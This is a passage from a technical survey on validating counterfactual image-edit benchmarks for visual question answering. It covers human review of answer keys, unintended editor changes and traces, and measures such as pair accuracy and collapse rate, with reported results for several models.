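A reviewer who answers blind sees only the picture and the question. If one person writes "a briefcase" and two write "a handbag", the builder learns that the picture is ambiguous. Answering this way takes longer, and someone must decide whether "a leather case" counts as a briefcase. Giving reviewers four options (the old answer, the new answer, "both" and "neither") avoids that step but narrows what they consider.

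In a family review, the reviewer sees every version of the picture with its assigned answer and checks that each answer fits its own picture and no other. For one edited pair, the reviewer makes four judgments instead of one, checking both answers against both pictures. The bag edit should fail because the original answer, "a handbag", still fits the new picture.

### Confirming displayed answers in IV-VQA

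Agarwal and colleagues used confirmation to check IV-VQA, whose edits erase objects that should not affect the answer. They started with the 27,621 edited items, about a quarter of the test set, on which at least one of their three models had changed its answer. They drew up to 100 of these for each of 65 question types, 4,960 in all. Three people saw each edited image with its question and recorded answer, and replied "yes", "no" or "ambiguous".

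All three people accepted the answer for 91.3% of the items, and the published percentages imply that at least two accepted it for 98.1%. At least one person rejected the answer for 3.9% of the items, and at least one called it ambiguous for 5.7%. All three rejected it for only about two items in the whole sample.

Any two reviewers gave the same reply for about 94% of items, but each said "yes" so often that chance alone would have produced about 93% agreement. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does but allows more than two judges, is about 0.17. Kappa is often low when nearly all replies are the same, so this doesn't prove that anyone was careless, but it does mean that one reviewer's objection was a poor guide to whether another would object. Some objections were probably mistakes, and two of the three reviewers probably missed some real problems.

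The study was meant to find out whether bad edits explained the models' false flips. SAAA, the most accurate of the three models, changed its answer on 7.85% of the edits. The table shows how far that rate would fall if doubtful items were as common among SAAA's flips as in the sample.

| Items treated as sound | Share of the sample | SAAA's flip rate without the rest |
|---|---|---|
| All three people said "yes" | 91.3% | 7.2% |
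| Nobody said "no" | 96.1% | 7.5% |
| At least two people said "yes" | 98.1% | 7.7% |

Even the strictest rule removes less than a tenth of the flips. This calculation assumes that SAAA's flips resemble the sample, which mixes flips by all three models and gives rare question types as much weight as common ones. If we assume more harshly that 8.7% of all 27,621 items were bad and that SAAA flipped on every one, its flip rate would fall to about 5.6%. Bad edits would therefore still not explain most of its flips.

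That conclusion holds only for errors that reviewers can detect when asked to confirm an answer. If erasing an object leaves two answers equally plausible, a reviewer shown only one of them may well accept it.

### Making people choose

*VisMin* (Awal, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2024) presents pairs of captioned images that differ in one object, attribute, number or spatial relation. An automatic filter discarded 75% of the generated images, and crowd workers checked the rest in four steps. At least four of five workers had to agree at each step.

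1. The picture looks natural, the caption makes sense, and the two match. Only 26% passed.
2. The edit made the requested change and no other. 80% passed.
3. The edit instruction changes one thing, and the old and new descriptions can't both be true. 84% passed.
4. The new caption follows the instruction. 95% passed.

If each rate applies to what the previous step let through, about one picture in six survived.

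The low rate in step 1 is mainly due to appearance. Only 37% of all pictures and 22% of those made to test spatial relations looked natural enough. An odd-looking picture can still have a clear answer, so these rejections don't measure errors in the answer key. The matching test comes closer to measuring them. Overall, 65% of pictures passed it, and 52% of those about number did, although all of them had already passed a check by a small vision-language model. Both that model and the image generators are now old.

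Step 3 doesn't require an image, so a builder can run it before editing, as CW-Bench's planner does. The instructions to workers include the example of changing "dog" to "puppy", which is invalid because a puppy is a dog.

Awal and colleagues also had five workers per item do the same matching tasks as the models, with "both" and "none" as extra options. Given one picture and two captions at a time, the workers chose the correct caption for both pictures of a pair in 82–89% of cases, depending on the type of change. So more than a tenth of the pairs that had passed all four steps failed this test. GPT-4o scored 95.5% on the object pairs, where people scored 86.9%, which suggests that some of the failures were workers' mistakes rather than flaws in the pictures.

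People did better, scoring 91–97%, when they saw one caption and two pictures, presumably because seeing the pictures side by side makes the difference easier to find. A reviewer who compares an edit with the original may therefore approve a change that is hard to see in the edited picture alone. Most tests show a model one picture at a time, so a fair check of the answer key should also show people one picture at a time.

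Le, Lal and Howard (2023) used a choice task to validate the images in *COCO-Counterfactuals*. They made 34,820 images in pairs, from captions that differ in one noun, such as "a glass of milk" and "a glass of water". Reviewers saw one image and both captions, without knowing which caption had produced the image, and chose one caption, "both" or "neither".

Reviewers chose the intended caption for 73.2% of the pictures, the wrong one for 13.3%, "neither" for 10.5% and "both" for 3.1%. Three people labelled a tenth of the pictures, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.74, far higher than in IV-VQA. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but a choice between captions gives reviewers less opportunity to agree by always saying yes.

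A pair is usable only if both of its pictures are usable. Reviewers matched 79.1% of the pictures made from original captions and 67.3% of those made from altered ones. Both pictures must therefore have passed in between 46% and 67% of pairs, below the 73% average for single pictures.

Le and colleagues examined 100 of the failures, and their findings show how much the wording of the task matters:

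- In 15 cases, both captions were true. For example, a picture of girls also fits a caption about kids. The instructions told reviewers to pick the more descriptive caption when both were valid, so many overlaps probably went down as wrong choices instead of "both".
- Another 15 were mistakes by the reviewers. If the sample is typical, a single reviewer wrongly failed about 4% of all the pictures.
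- Most of the others were failures by the image generator, but often in details that didn't matter to the change. In one pair, a cat walks through a kitchen in one picture and a field in the other, as intended, but both pictures lack the eating tray that the captions mention.

The missing tray would not matter for the question "Where is the cat?" Someone building question-and-answer pairs should therefore ask reviewers that question instead of asking whether a whole description fits.

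### Reviewing families at seven seconds an item

Cui and colleagues had far more pictures to check for DreamRealm and hired 12 reviewers from professional annotation companies. In the first round, one reviewer saw each edited picture with its proposed answer, judged whether the picture supported the answer, and discarded the item if unsure. Each reviewer handled 500 items an hour, or about seven seconds per item. Le and colleagues paid for 218 hours, or about 19 seconds per judgment. Choosing between captions evidently takes longer than confirming one answer, although the two projects also used different companies.

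The service charged 0.0568 yuan per item (less than one US cent), while generating a picture cost 0.35 yuan. At this speed, checking all 137,097 successful edits once would take about 274 hours and cost about 7,800 yuan, less than a sixth of the cost of making them. A second independent check would therefore have added little to the budget. The first round had only one reviewer per item, so agreement between reviewers cannot be calculated.

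The second round was a family review. Let I₀ be the original picture and a₀ its correct answer, and let I₁ to I_K be the edited versions, with answers a₁ to a_K. For the question q, the rule is

Valid(Iᵢ, q, aⱼ) = 1 if i = j, and 0 otherwise.

A family with three edits has four pictures and four answers, so the reviewer must consider 16 picture-answer pairs. Checking each picture only against its own answer covers four of them.

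One of the project's examples shows why the other 12 matter. A photograph shows a spatula to the left of a pizza, and the question is where the spatula is. The wrong answers the team collected from a model include "Beside the pizza, on its right" and "Right of the pizza, near the top edge." These differ in meaning, so a program that removes duplicate answers could keep both. But a picture made for the second answer would also fit the first. A reviewer who checked each answer only against its own picture would accept both pairs.

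Cui and colleagues report that reviewers rarely found such cross-matches and removed the affected pair when they did. If a reviewer's work failed this quality check, the team reassigned all of that person's items to someone else.

The final dataset has 43,483 approved pairs, or 32% of the successful edits. The other 68% includes pictures that reviewers were unsure about, as well as duplicate pictures and answers that the team removed after the review, so it isn't an error rate. The published counts don't break down the losses by reason, so someone choosing an image editor can't tell how many of the lost pairs had a wrong answer. The share kept ranged from 24% to 53% across three batches.

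*MinCU* (Mu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether models can spot small changes, had two reviewers independently rate each pair as excellent, good, fair or poor. Only pairs that both rated "excellent" were kept, which removed about 15% of those left after automatic scoring. Requiring two approvals catches more bad pairs but also discards more good ones. If each reviewer wrongly fails 4% of good pairs, as in the estimate from COCO-Counterfactuals, the rule loses up to 8% of them. Using a single rating also mixes the correctness of the change with the quality of the picture.

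### Datasets without human answers

Some dataset builders release edited pictures without asking anyone what the new answer is. XAITK's *The Counterfactual Visual Question Answering (VQA) Dataset* describes 484 edits made at SRI International. A person looked at each photograph and its question, then edited the picture to make the question hard to answer consistently. They could fill in a box, fill in everything outside a box, turn the picture black and white, or zoom in on part of it.

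The dataset's creators collected no human answers for the edited pictures because researchers were still working out how to produce such examples. The creators say the dataset therefore can't be used to train models for consistency. It can't be used to measure consistency either, because some of the edits may have changed the correct answer. For example, turning a photograph of a red bus black and white removes the evidence for its colour, and zooming in may cut a bus out of the frame. Researchers can still use the pictures as intended, to study how people choose edits and which edits make useful explanations.

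Sun and colleagues have an answer key for PriVE-Bench, their test of unusual objects and altered brain scans, but they do not report human accuracy, agreement or the number of reviewers. Apart from filtering and quality control, they rely on models' accuracy on the original pictures. That accuracy, averaged across eight models, was 83–86% for missing parts, counting and common objects, but only 66% for fashion items and 53% for the scans.

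Low scores on the originals could mean that the questions are unclear or that the models are weak. On common objects, GPT-5 scored 72.6% on the originals and 85.1% on the edited versions, which is particularly odd because the originals are the ones that match expectations. Having a few people answer the same questions would show whether the answer key or the model was wrong. Even high accuracy on the originals wouldn't validate the edits, since an edit can spoil a clear picture.

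### What 5% wrong labels do to the scores

Suppose a test has 1,000 answer-changing pairs. In 50 of them the edit failed, so the old answer is still correct, but the answer key lists the new one. A perfect model gives the old answer to both images in those 50 pairs and is marked wrong on the edited one. Its pair accuracy, the share of pairs with both answers marked correct, is 95%.

The same errors raise the collapse rate. This is the share of pairs in which the model gives the same answer twice, counting only pairs with at least one answer marked right. All 1,000 pairs count here, because the model is right about every original. It repeats its answer in 50 of them, so its collapse rate is 5% instead of zero, as if it had ignored the evidence in those pairs, even though it used the evidence every time.

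Other kinds of label error lower pair accuracy without raising the collapse rate. If the editor draws six legs and the key lists five, a perfect model changes its answer from four to six. The pair is marked wrong, but it doesn't count as a collapse because the answer changed. With a mixture of the two kinds of error, 5% wrong labels on the edited images would add between zero and five points to a perfect model's collapse rate. The originals can have wrong labels too. If 5% of the labels on each side are wrong, independently of each other, a perfect model can reach a pair accuracy of at most about 90%.

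Wrong labels matter most for the best models. In the earlier example with 50 failed edits, a model that gets 98% of the 950 sound pairs right scores 93.1%, and 50 of its 69 recorded errors are errors in the answer key. For a model that gets half of the sound pairs right, the key accounts for only 50 of 525 recorded errors. A 5% error rate in the labels therefore hardly affects a finding that models fail on half the pairs, but it can make a comparison between two models above 90% meaningless. A model that scores 97% on this test must have matched some of the wrong labels, perhaps because it makes the same mistakes as the verifier that approved them.

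With answer-preserving edits, 5% wrong labels would likewise give a perfect model a false-flip rate of 5%.

### What builders should publish

Awal and colleagues publish more of the necessary information than most. To judge an answer key, a user needs at least these facts:

- **The task.** This means the exact question that reviewers answered, and whether they could see the intended answer or the original picture.
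- **The sample.** Builders who check only some of the items should state how many and how they chose them. If reviewers find 15 errors in a random sample of 300, the error rate in the whole dataset could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.
- **The reviewers.** The user needs the number of people per item, the rule for keeping an item, and their agreement before any discussion, both raw and corrected for chance.
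- **The losses.** Builders should give separate counts of the items they removed for a wrong answer, for ambiguity, for poor picture quality and for duplication. They should break these down by type of edit, since changes of number fail much more often than changes of colour.
- **Human accuracy on the released pairs.** New people who took no part in the selection should answer blind, one picture at a time. Their pair accuracy gives models' scores a human benchmark, and the pairs on which they agree with each other but not with the key are the first ones to recheck.

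## Unintended changes and traces left by the editor

A reviewer can confirm that an edited picture has the right new answer and still miss other changes the editor made. An edited pair is useful only if the intended change is the only difference that matters, and an editor can violate this condition in three ways.

An image editor may change something outside the intended region. *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes editors that alter a person's hair and skin when asked to add glasses, and shift the lighting of a whole scene when asked to remove a sign. Suppose the question is roughly how old a woman in a portrait is, and a tester adds glasses as an answer-preserving edit. If the editor also smooths her skin, a model that lowers its estimate has responded to real evidence, but the tester wrongly counts the change as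 an error. With answer-changing edits, unintended changes can make a model look better than it is. If the editor changes a shop sign from "OPEN" to "CLOSED" and also darkens the window, a model that switches its answer may be responding only to the darker window.

The editor may also leave traces of the old content, such as a shadow or a reflection. Suppose the editor erases one of three parasols from a beach photograph but leaves its shadow on the sand. A model that still answers "three" might have counted the shadows, but the tester would conclude that it ignored the visual evidence.

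Finally, the editor may leave a statistical trace, a faint regularity in the pixels that marks a picture as generated. Suppose that in a collection of shop pictures, every open shop was photographed with a camera and every closed one was made by a generator. A program trained on half of the collection could classify the other half correctly by recognising the generator's trace, without reading the shop signs. Correct answers for both the original and the edited picture therefore don't prove that a model used the evidence.

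### Measuring change outside the region

The simplest measure is a difference map, which shows the absolute difference between the original and edited pictures at each pixel, averaged over red, green and blue. Averaging the map over the whole picture isn't much use because, as *Agent Banana* (2026) points out, whole-image measures penalise the requested change as heavily as damage to the background. Builders therefore mask the region that the edit should change and compare only the pixels outside it.

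Several measures can make that comparison. PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) converts the average squared pixel difference into decibels, and higher values mean the pictures are more alike. At 23 decibels, the typical difference is about 18 steps on the 256-step brightness scale, and every further 6 decibels halves it. SSIM (structural similarity) compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and equals 1 for identical pictures. LPIPS, a perceptual distance, compares the features a neural network extracts from each picture. It equals 0 for identical pictures and is meant to match what people notice more closely than pixel differences do.

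Ding and colleagues built a pass-or-fail check from pixel and structural differences. Their program counts a pixel p as changed, Δ(p) = 1, if its colour and the sharpness of nearby edges differ enough between the pictures, or if the local SSIM is too low. Otherwise Δ(p) = 0. The share of changed pixels outside the mask M is

r_out = (1 / N_out) · Σ Δ(p), summed over all pixels p outside M,

where N_out is the number of pixels outside the mask. The same calculation inside the mask gives r_in. An edit passes if r_in is above 10% and r_out is below 30%.

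Suppose a picture has 1,000,000 pixels and the mask around a bus covers 50,000 of them. The editor changes 40,000 pixels inside the mask, so r_in is 80%. It also changes 190,000 of the 950,000 pixels outside, so r_out is 20%. The edit passes, although the editor changed almost five times as many pixels outside the mask as inside.

A generous limit makes sense for editors that redraw the whole picture, because they introduce small differences everywhere. But r_out only measures how much changed, so an edit can stay within the limit and still change the answer to some questions. For example, a road sign that covers 2,000 pixels makes up only 0.2% of the area outside this mask, so the editor could rewrite it completely without coming near the limit.

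Editors also tend to shift or rescale a picture slightly, which makes almost every edge show up as a difference. Ding and colleagues correct for this by matching landmarks in the two pictures and estimating how far each part has moved. But the correction could hide a real fault. If the editor moved a cyclist across a lane marking, the program might move her back before comparing the pictures.

The source of the mask matters too. *Agent Banana* derives it from the difference map, using an automatic threshold to separate large changes from small ones, and measures only the area of small changes. If the editor repainted a distant building, the program could treat the building as part of the edit and leave it out of the measurement. Drawing the mask from the instruction, before looking at the result, avoids this problem.

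These numbers don't identify what changed, so some evaluations ask a vision-language model to compare the pictures. In *GEditBench v2* (2026), the judge model checks outside the target area for changes in style and for colour or lighting that has spilled over from the edit. Such a judge can recognise that a rewritten sign is worse than faint noise, but Yosef and colleagues found that models miss most small differences.

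### How well current editors preserve the rest

*PICABench* (Pu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) measured how well 900 edits preserved the area outside the edit and rendered physical effects. People marked the places where a physical effect should be visible, and GPT-5 answered yes/no questions about each place in the edited picture. The table gives the results for edits that test reflections. Its last column converts the PSNR outside the edited area into an approximate pixel difference.

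| Editor | Reflection checks passed | PSNR outside the edit | Typical difference, in steps of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 70% | 27.0 dB | 11 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 68% | 24.6 dB | 15 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 63% | 21.6 dB | 21 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 62% | 17.2 dB | 35 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 58% | 26.9 dB | 11 |
| Bagel | 49% | 33.1 dB | 6 |

Bagel left the rest of the picture closest to the original and passed the fewest reflection checks. An editor that changes very little will naturally produce both results. Even Nano Banana Pro failed three in ten reflection checks, so anyone building a question that involves a mirror or a shop window should inspect every edited picture.

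Later tests show that preservation remains imperfect. *SR-Edit* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer version of Qwen-Image-Edit on 578 edits with human-drawn masks. Outside the masks, its SSIM was 0.87 and its LPIPS 0.08, compared with 0.76 and 0.16 for the much older InstructPix2Pix. On remote-sensing images, *RS-RIE-Bench* (2026) found that GPT and Gemini kept roads, trees and surrounding buildings fairly stable, while Grok often reconstructed the entire image. *MIEScore* (2026), whose tests include GPT-Image-2, concludes that editors still need to better balance making the change with preserving the rest of the image.

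Drawn worksheets give a clearer count of failures, because any altered line is an error. Sugiyama, Oyama and Kataoka (2026), in *Image-Space Rule Discovery*, asked editors to solve small visual problems on the page, such as marking the point where two lines cross. Nano Banana Pro met the target on 53.0% of worksheets, and on 48.7% it also left everything else intact, so about one in twelve of the worksheets that met the target had damage elsewhere. For Qwen-Image-Edit, the figures were 19.0% and 13.4%, or about three in ten. InstructPix2Pix met the target 322 times and preserved the rest in only one of those cases. These rates may not carry over to photographs, which are very different from black lines on a white page, but they show that an editor can make the requested change and still damage the rest of the image.

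Training editors to avoid unintended changes has had modest results. Chen and colleagues used a vision-language model to list each edit's missing and unrequested changes, then rewarded the editor for keeping both lists short. On 600 examples, this reduced pixel change outside the target by 8.4%. The reduction was probably small partly because the reward penalises only the changes that the judging model detects.

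Wang and colleagues instead correct the picture while the editor is generating it. Their program makes a quick draft of the edit, infers from it which areas should stay the same, and pushes those areas back towards the original. This raised Qwen-Image-Edit's SSIM outside the masks from 0.87 to 0.94. The correction can also spoil the edit. When the instruction was to replace a wooden cabin with a tent, the editor produced a mix of the two, which would be useless for a question about either.

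### Shadows and reflections

A perfectly preserved background can be a fault, as in the earlier example of a new lamp with the old lamp's shadow. According to *GeoRemover* (2025), object-removal tools trained to keep strictly to the mask leave behind shadows and reflections outside it, while those with more freedom may erase other objects. The paper's method first removes the object from a map of the scene's geometry, such as the distance to each surface, and then renders a new picture from the result. The shadow should disappear because the object that cast it is no longer in the geometry.

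Pu and colleagues' results suggest that the same tension affects instruction-based editors. When they described the expected physical result in the instruction, Bagel's pass rate across all types of check rose from 45% to 66%, but its PSNR outside the edit fell from 28.4 to 15.2 decibels. They attribute the fall to a trade-off between realism and preservation. Some of it may not be damage, since a correctly updated shadow outside the program's mask also counts as a change.

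Builders can avoid penalising correct shadows by deciding before the edit which effects should change along with the object, and including them in the mask. This isn't always easy. When Wen and colleagues removed a television from a living room, the pink LED glow on the wall behind it also vanished. That is reasonable if the light belonged to the television, but it changed the answer to "What colour is the light on the wall?", even though the wall lay outside the mask.

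It also helps to check for leftover traces as a separate step. The first question on the checklist in *VibeEdit* (2026) is whether the removed object is gone, and the next is whether any outline, fragment or shadow of it is still visible. For added objects, the questions cover contact with the ground, shadows and anything that should be in front of the object. A reviewer asked only to confirm that two parasols remain on the beach could easily overlook the shadow left by a third.

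### Putting the original through the same generator

If one picture in a pair comes from a camera and the other from a generator, a builder can remove that difference by having the generator redraw the camera picture with its content unchanged. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* had a particular reason to do this, because it gave models up to 32 example pictures with answers before asking the real question. If only the pictures with unusual answers had come from Gemini, a model might have learned from the examples that Gemini's texture means the usual answer is wrong. The team therefore also used Gemini to generate or redraw the unedited pictures. They put both kinds through the same human review and reduced them all to 512 pixels square.

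The two sides still went through Gemini a different number of times. For the colour questions, Gemini generated a pink flamingo and then edited it to make, for example, a green one, so the pink picture had one pass and the green picture had two. The same was true of the traffic-sign and spatial-relation pictures. If each pass leaves a trace, the edited pictures would carry more traces. A builder could equalise the passes by starting from a black flamingo and editing one copy to pink and another to green.

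Redrawing can also introduce errors, because a generator may alter a picture even when it has nothing to add. Some of Sugiyama and colleagues' worksheets required no edit. In at least 94 cases, the small editor FLUX.2 Klein correctly added no mark to such a worksheet but changed its printed content. A redrawn original therefore needs its answer checked, just as an edited picture does.

### Repeating the study with another editor

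Repeating an experiment with a second editor tests whether the result depends on peculiarities of the first. Wen and colleagues used Nano Banana 2 to remove objects from scenes and compared which objects mattered most to people's and models' descriptions. They then remade all 1,306 edited scenes with MAT, an older GAN-based inpainter, using the same masks. All 19 models still agreed with people significantly less than people agreed with each other, and the models were still excessively sensitive to size.

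This makes it unlikely that a quirk of Nano Banana 2 produced the findings. It is weaker evidence about the size of the gap, because the team reran the models on the MAT pictures but does not report collecting new human descriptions of them. If the human descriptions were still of the Nano Banana 2 versions, the models and the people described slightly different pictures, which could by itself reduce their agreement.

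Wen and colleagues also checked directly for changes outside the masks. Removing a large object might disturb more of the remaining picture, which would make models seem more sensitive to size than they are. But PSNR outside the mask was only weakly related to object size (r = −0.17), so size explains about 3% of its variation. GPT-5.4-nano was the only model whose descriptions were related to these outside changes significantly more or less strongly than people's were. The changes may have influenced the descriptions of both models and people, but they don't explain why the two differ.

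Ding and colleagues repeated part of their test of model explanations with FLUX.2 Max instead of Google's image model. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an answer and explanation consistent with the edited picture in 60% of tests with FLUX pictures and 61% with Google's. Gemini therefore showed no sign of benefiting from pictures made by another Google model, although the margins of error, about five points each way, would hide a small effect. Replacing the language model that extracted the concepts and judged the answers made a larger difference, lowering the scores to 54% and 53%.

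Agreement between two editors can't rule out a fault they share. If both leave shadows behind, for instance, the results will match but still be wrong.

### Editing somewhere else, or not using an editor

Another control is to make an edit of about the same size in a distractor region, which leaves a similar trace but doesn't change the correct answer. If a model changes its answer as often after these edits as after relevant ones, it may be reacting to the editing itself. Zhu and colleagues ran this control on five models, and all five changed their answers less often after the irrelevant edits.

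Edits of the same size may still leave different amounts of damage, because repainting a patch of sky is easier than changing one digit on a label. Builders can match the two edits more closely by making the same kind of change in both, such as altering a digit that the question depends on and a digit elsewhere that it doesn't. They should also check that the second edit left the answer-relevant region unchanged.

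Rendering both pictures from a known scene avoids the need for an editor. If the scene is three-dimensional, the renderer also computes the new shadows and reflections that result from the builder's change. This is the strongest control against all three faults, but it works only for scenes that a builder can construct. A model might handle computer-drawn parasols very differently from a photograph of a crowded beach.

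Three quarters of VisualFLIP's pairs are rendered rather than edited, so editing faults can't account for most of its results. The results for the edited mathematics diagrams are less secure. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their controls for artefacts were "limited to manual inspection only", with no perceptual measure and no study with annotators. Their inspection removed pairs with visible noise, blur or bad boundaries, but it could not have removed traces that people don't see.

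### Whether better editors make this harmless

Wen and colleagues write that older inpainters left visible traces, but that Nano Banana 2's pictures were good enough that neither the people nor the models in their study detected any artefacts. Their study didn't test this directly. They asked reviewers whether the target object was gone and asked participants to describe the scene, but didn't ask either group whether the picture looked edited.

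For faults that people can see, the optimism is partly justified. Recent editors preserve more of the picture than InstructPix2Pix did, and human review can catch many of the remaining errors. Invisible traces are a different problem, because a program might learn to detect them even when the picture looks natural. Wang and colleagues measured what may be such a trace. Inside and outside the edited region, they identified the pixels responsible for half of the total change in that area. These pixels formed about 100 connected patches inside the region and 1,472 outside it. Changes so faint and scattered are hard for a person to notice, but they remain in the pixel values a model receives.

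A vision-language model may not be able to use the traces left by the editor, because many models shrink a picture or compress it heavily before processing it, which may destroy them. Luo and colleagues' probe may have detected such a trace.

The editor's traces are a risk mainly when a probe or model trains on the pairs, because it can learn to connect those traces with particular answers. A more realistic editor won't necessarily prevent this. A model that answers each picture separately and has never trained on similar pairs has had no opportunity to learn that connection, so a trace too faint to see probably does little harm.

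Pasting the original pixels back outside the mask removes unintended changes there, but it can make the editor's trace more informative, because the only generated pixels left are in the region that determines the answer. A tool that only detected generated pixels would then seem to have found the evidence every time.

Builders can make the trace less useful without removing it. If they turn some open shops into closed ones and an equal number of closed shops into open ones, an edited picture is no more likely to show a closed shop than an open one. If they also add answer-preserving edits, an edited picture doesn't imply a changed answer. They can then train a small classifier to tell edited pictures from originals using only the area outside the answer-relevant region. If it succeeds on new pictures, there is a detectable difference unrelated to the evidence. If it fails, a more powerful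 model might still find one.

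## Scoring models on edited pairs

A model can score well on one measure of performance on edited pairs and badly on another. The measures differ mainly in how they treat a pair when the model gets only one of its two answers right.

### Four measures on ten invented pairs

Suppose a test has ten answer-changing pairs, each with a four-option question. A model sees the twenty pictures one at a time and gives these answers:

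| Pair | Correct answers (original, edited) | Model's answers | Which are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red, blue | red, blue | Both |
| 2 | three, four | three, four | Both |
| 3 | left, right | left, right | Both |
| 4 | apple, pear | apple, pear | Both |
| 5 | umbrella, newspaper | umbrella, newspaper | Both |
| 6 | two, three | two, two | Original only |
| 7 | cat, dog | dog, dog | Edited only |
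| 8 | round, square | round, triangular | Original only |
| 9 | bus, tram | lorry, tram | Edited only |
| 10 | five, six | four, four | Neither |

The model got both answers right in five of the ten pairs, so its pair accuracy is 50%.

The collapse rate, which Zhu and colleagues introduced with VisualFLIP, covers only the nine pairs with at least one right answer. The model repeated its answer in two of them (pairs 6 and 7), so its collapse rate is 22%. Pair 10 doesn't count because a model that is wrong both times may be unable to do the task. The rate is the same whichever picture is the original.

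CW-Bench uses a correctness flip rate. If A is the accuracy on originals, B the accuracy on edited pictures and P the pair accuracy, then

flip rate = A + B − 2P.

This equals the share of pairs with exactly one right answer, which here is 70% + 70% − 100% = 40%. The name is confusing because a model that answers "two" for both images in pair 6 raises its flip rate. Its answer stays the same, but is right for the original image and wrong for the edited one.

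Measuring false flips requires answer-preserving edits. Suppose the tester also makes one such edit of each original, and the model changes its answer after two of them, from "left" to "right" in pair 3 and from "lorry" to "bus" in pair 9. The false-flip rate is 20%, but the model's accuracy is still 70% because one change made a right answer wrong and the other made a wrong answer right.

Two programs that don't use the images are useful for comparison. One always gives the correct answer for the original image, and the other picks one of the four options at random each time.

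| Measure | The model | Constant answerer | Random answerer (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on originals | 70% | 100% | 25% |
| Accuracy on edited pictures | 70% | 0% | 25% |
| Pair accuracy | 50% | 0% | 6% |
| Collapse rate | 22% | 100% | 29% |
| Correctness flip rate | 40% | 100% | 38% |
| False flips | 20% | 0% | 75% |

The constant answerer has a perfect false-flip rate of zero, and the random answerer's collapse rate is not much worse than the model's. With k options, random answers give a collapse rate of 2/(2k − 1), which is 67% for two options, 29% for four and 11% for ten. A low collapse rate on questions with many possible answers is therefore unimpressive by itself. High pair accuracy is harder to get by luck, since random answers score only 1/k².

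### What VisualFLIP found

Zhu and colleagues ran 24 models on VisualFLIP's 687 pairs in May 2026, sending the two pictures of each pair in separate requests. These are ten of the results:

| Model (tested May 2026) | Accuracy on single pictures | Pair accuracy | Collapse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.5% | 81.2% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 87.3% | 80.2% | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.4% | 78.6% | 5.8% |
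| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1% | 77.1% | 10.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.5% | 57.2% | 13.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 67.4% | 52.5% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 63.0% | 45.3% | 27.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54.8% | 41.6% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4o | 46.9% | 23.3% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.7% | 9.2% | 53.0% |

With 687 pairs, the margin of error on the top scores is about three points either way, so the ranking of the top three models is not very reliable.

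The published percentages imply that Gemini 3.5 Flash got both answers right in 558 pairs, collapsed in 47, got one right without repeating itself in 39, and got neither right in 43. The corresponding counts for GPT-5-mini are 311, 153, 90 and 133. GPT-5-mini's collapse rate is almost four times as high, but collapses make up a similar share of each model's failed pairs (41% for GPT-5-mini and 36% for Gemini). GPT-5-mini's higher collapse rate is therefore mostly due to its failing more pairs overall.

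Accuracy also depends on what the edit changes. Gemini 3.5 Flash got 90.5% of pairs right when the edit changed an attribute such as a colour or a printed value, but only 70.7% when it changed a position and 68.6% when it changed a rule. Claude Opus 4.7 scored lowest on changes of number (43.2%, against 74.0% for attributes). On the program-drawn puzzles, models' accuracy fell most on tracing paths and connections and least on arithmetic.

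Five small models that could use image tools did no better than the model they were all built from, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Their pair accuracy was 7–11%, against 9.2% without the tools, and they still collapsed in 43–53% of eligible pairs.

### Truncated answers

Kimi K2.6 has the lowest collapse rate of all 24 models, although it got fewer than half the pairs right. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that getting pairs right and updating answers can improve at different rates. Blank answers may also explain the low collapse rate. Each model had at most 4,096 tokens per response, and if it ran out before stating its answer, the answer was recorded as blank. A blank never matches anything, so a pair with a blank can't count as a collapse.

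Suppose that, with unlimited tokens, a model would get both answers right in 60 of 100 pairs, give the same answer twice in another 20, with one of the two right, and get both wrong in the remaining 20. Its collapse rate would be 20 out of 80, or 25%. Now suppose a token limit cuts off one response in five at random. Both responses are complete in only 64% of the pairs with repeated answers, which leaves about 13 collapses. The number of pairs with at least one right answer falls less sharply, to about 74, so the collapse rate drops to 17%. Pair accuracy drops from 60% to 38%.

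The model uses the evidence just as well as before, but its pair accuracy is now low and its collapse rate makes it look better than it is. Kimi K2.6's scores fit this pattern, though they don't prove that truncation was the cause. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge the bias. Reporting the number of blank responses next to each collapse rate would let readers judge how large the bias is.

### Editing something irrelevant

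A model that changes its answer at the slightest disturbance will rarely collapse. Zhu and colleagues ran a distractor-edit control on five models, which helps identify models like this. The last column below is an estimate from their figures.

| Model (tested May 2026) | Answer changed after relevant edit | False flips | Estimated share where the evidence changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 96% | 2% | 96% |
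| GLM-4.6V | 77% | 18% | 72% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76% | 20% | 70% |
| GPT-5-mini | 81% | 40% | 68% |
| Grok 4.3 | 76% | 25% | 68% |

If r is the rate of changes after relevant edits and f is the false-flip rate, the estimate is (r − f)/(1 − f). This assumes that instability changes the answer in a share f of the pairs where the evidence had no effect. GPT-5-mini is second best before this correction and level with Grok 4.3 at the bottom after it, though gaps of a few points between the last four models are too small to be meaningful.

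The assumption of an even rate is crude, because instability is concentrated in certain questions. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on up to 15 slightly altered versions of each picture. GPT-5.5 changed its answer on 41 questions, and the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B also changed its answer on 31 of them. A tester should therefore make the distractor edits on the same pictures, with the same questions, as the answer-changing edits, because a false-flip rate measured on an easier set would be too low.

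### Asking about both pictures in one conversation

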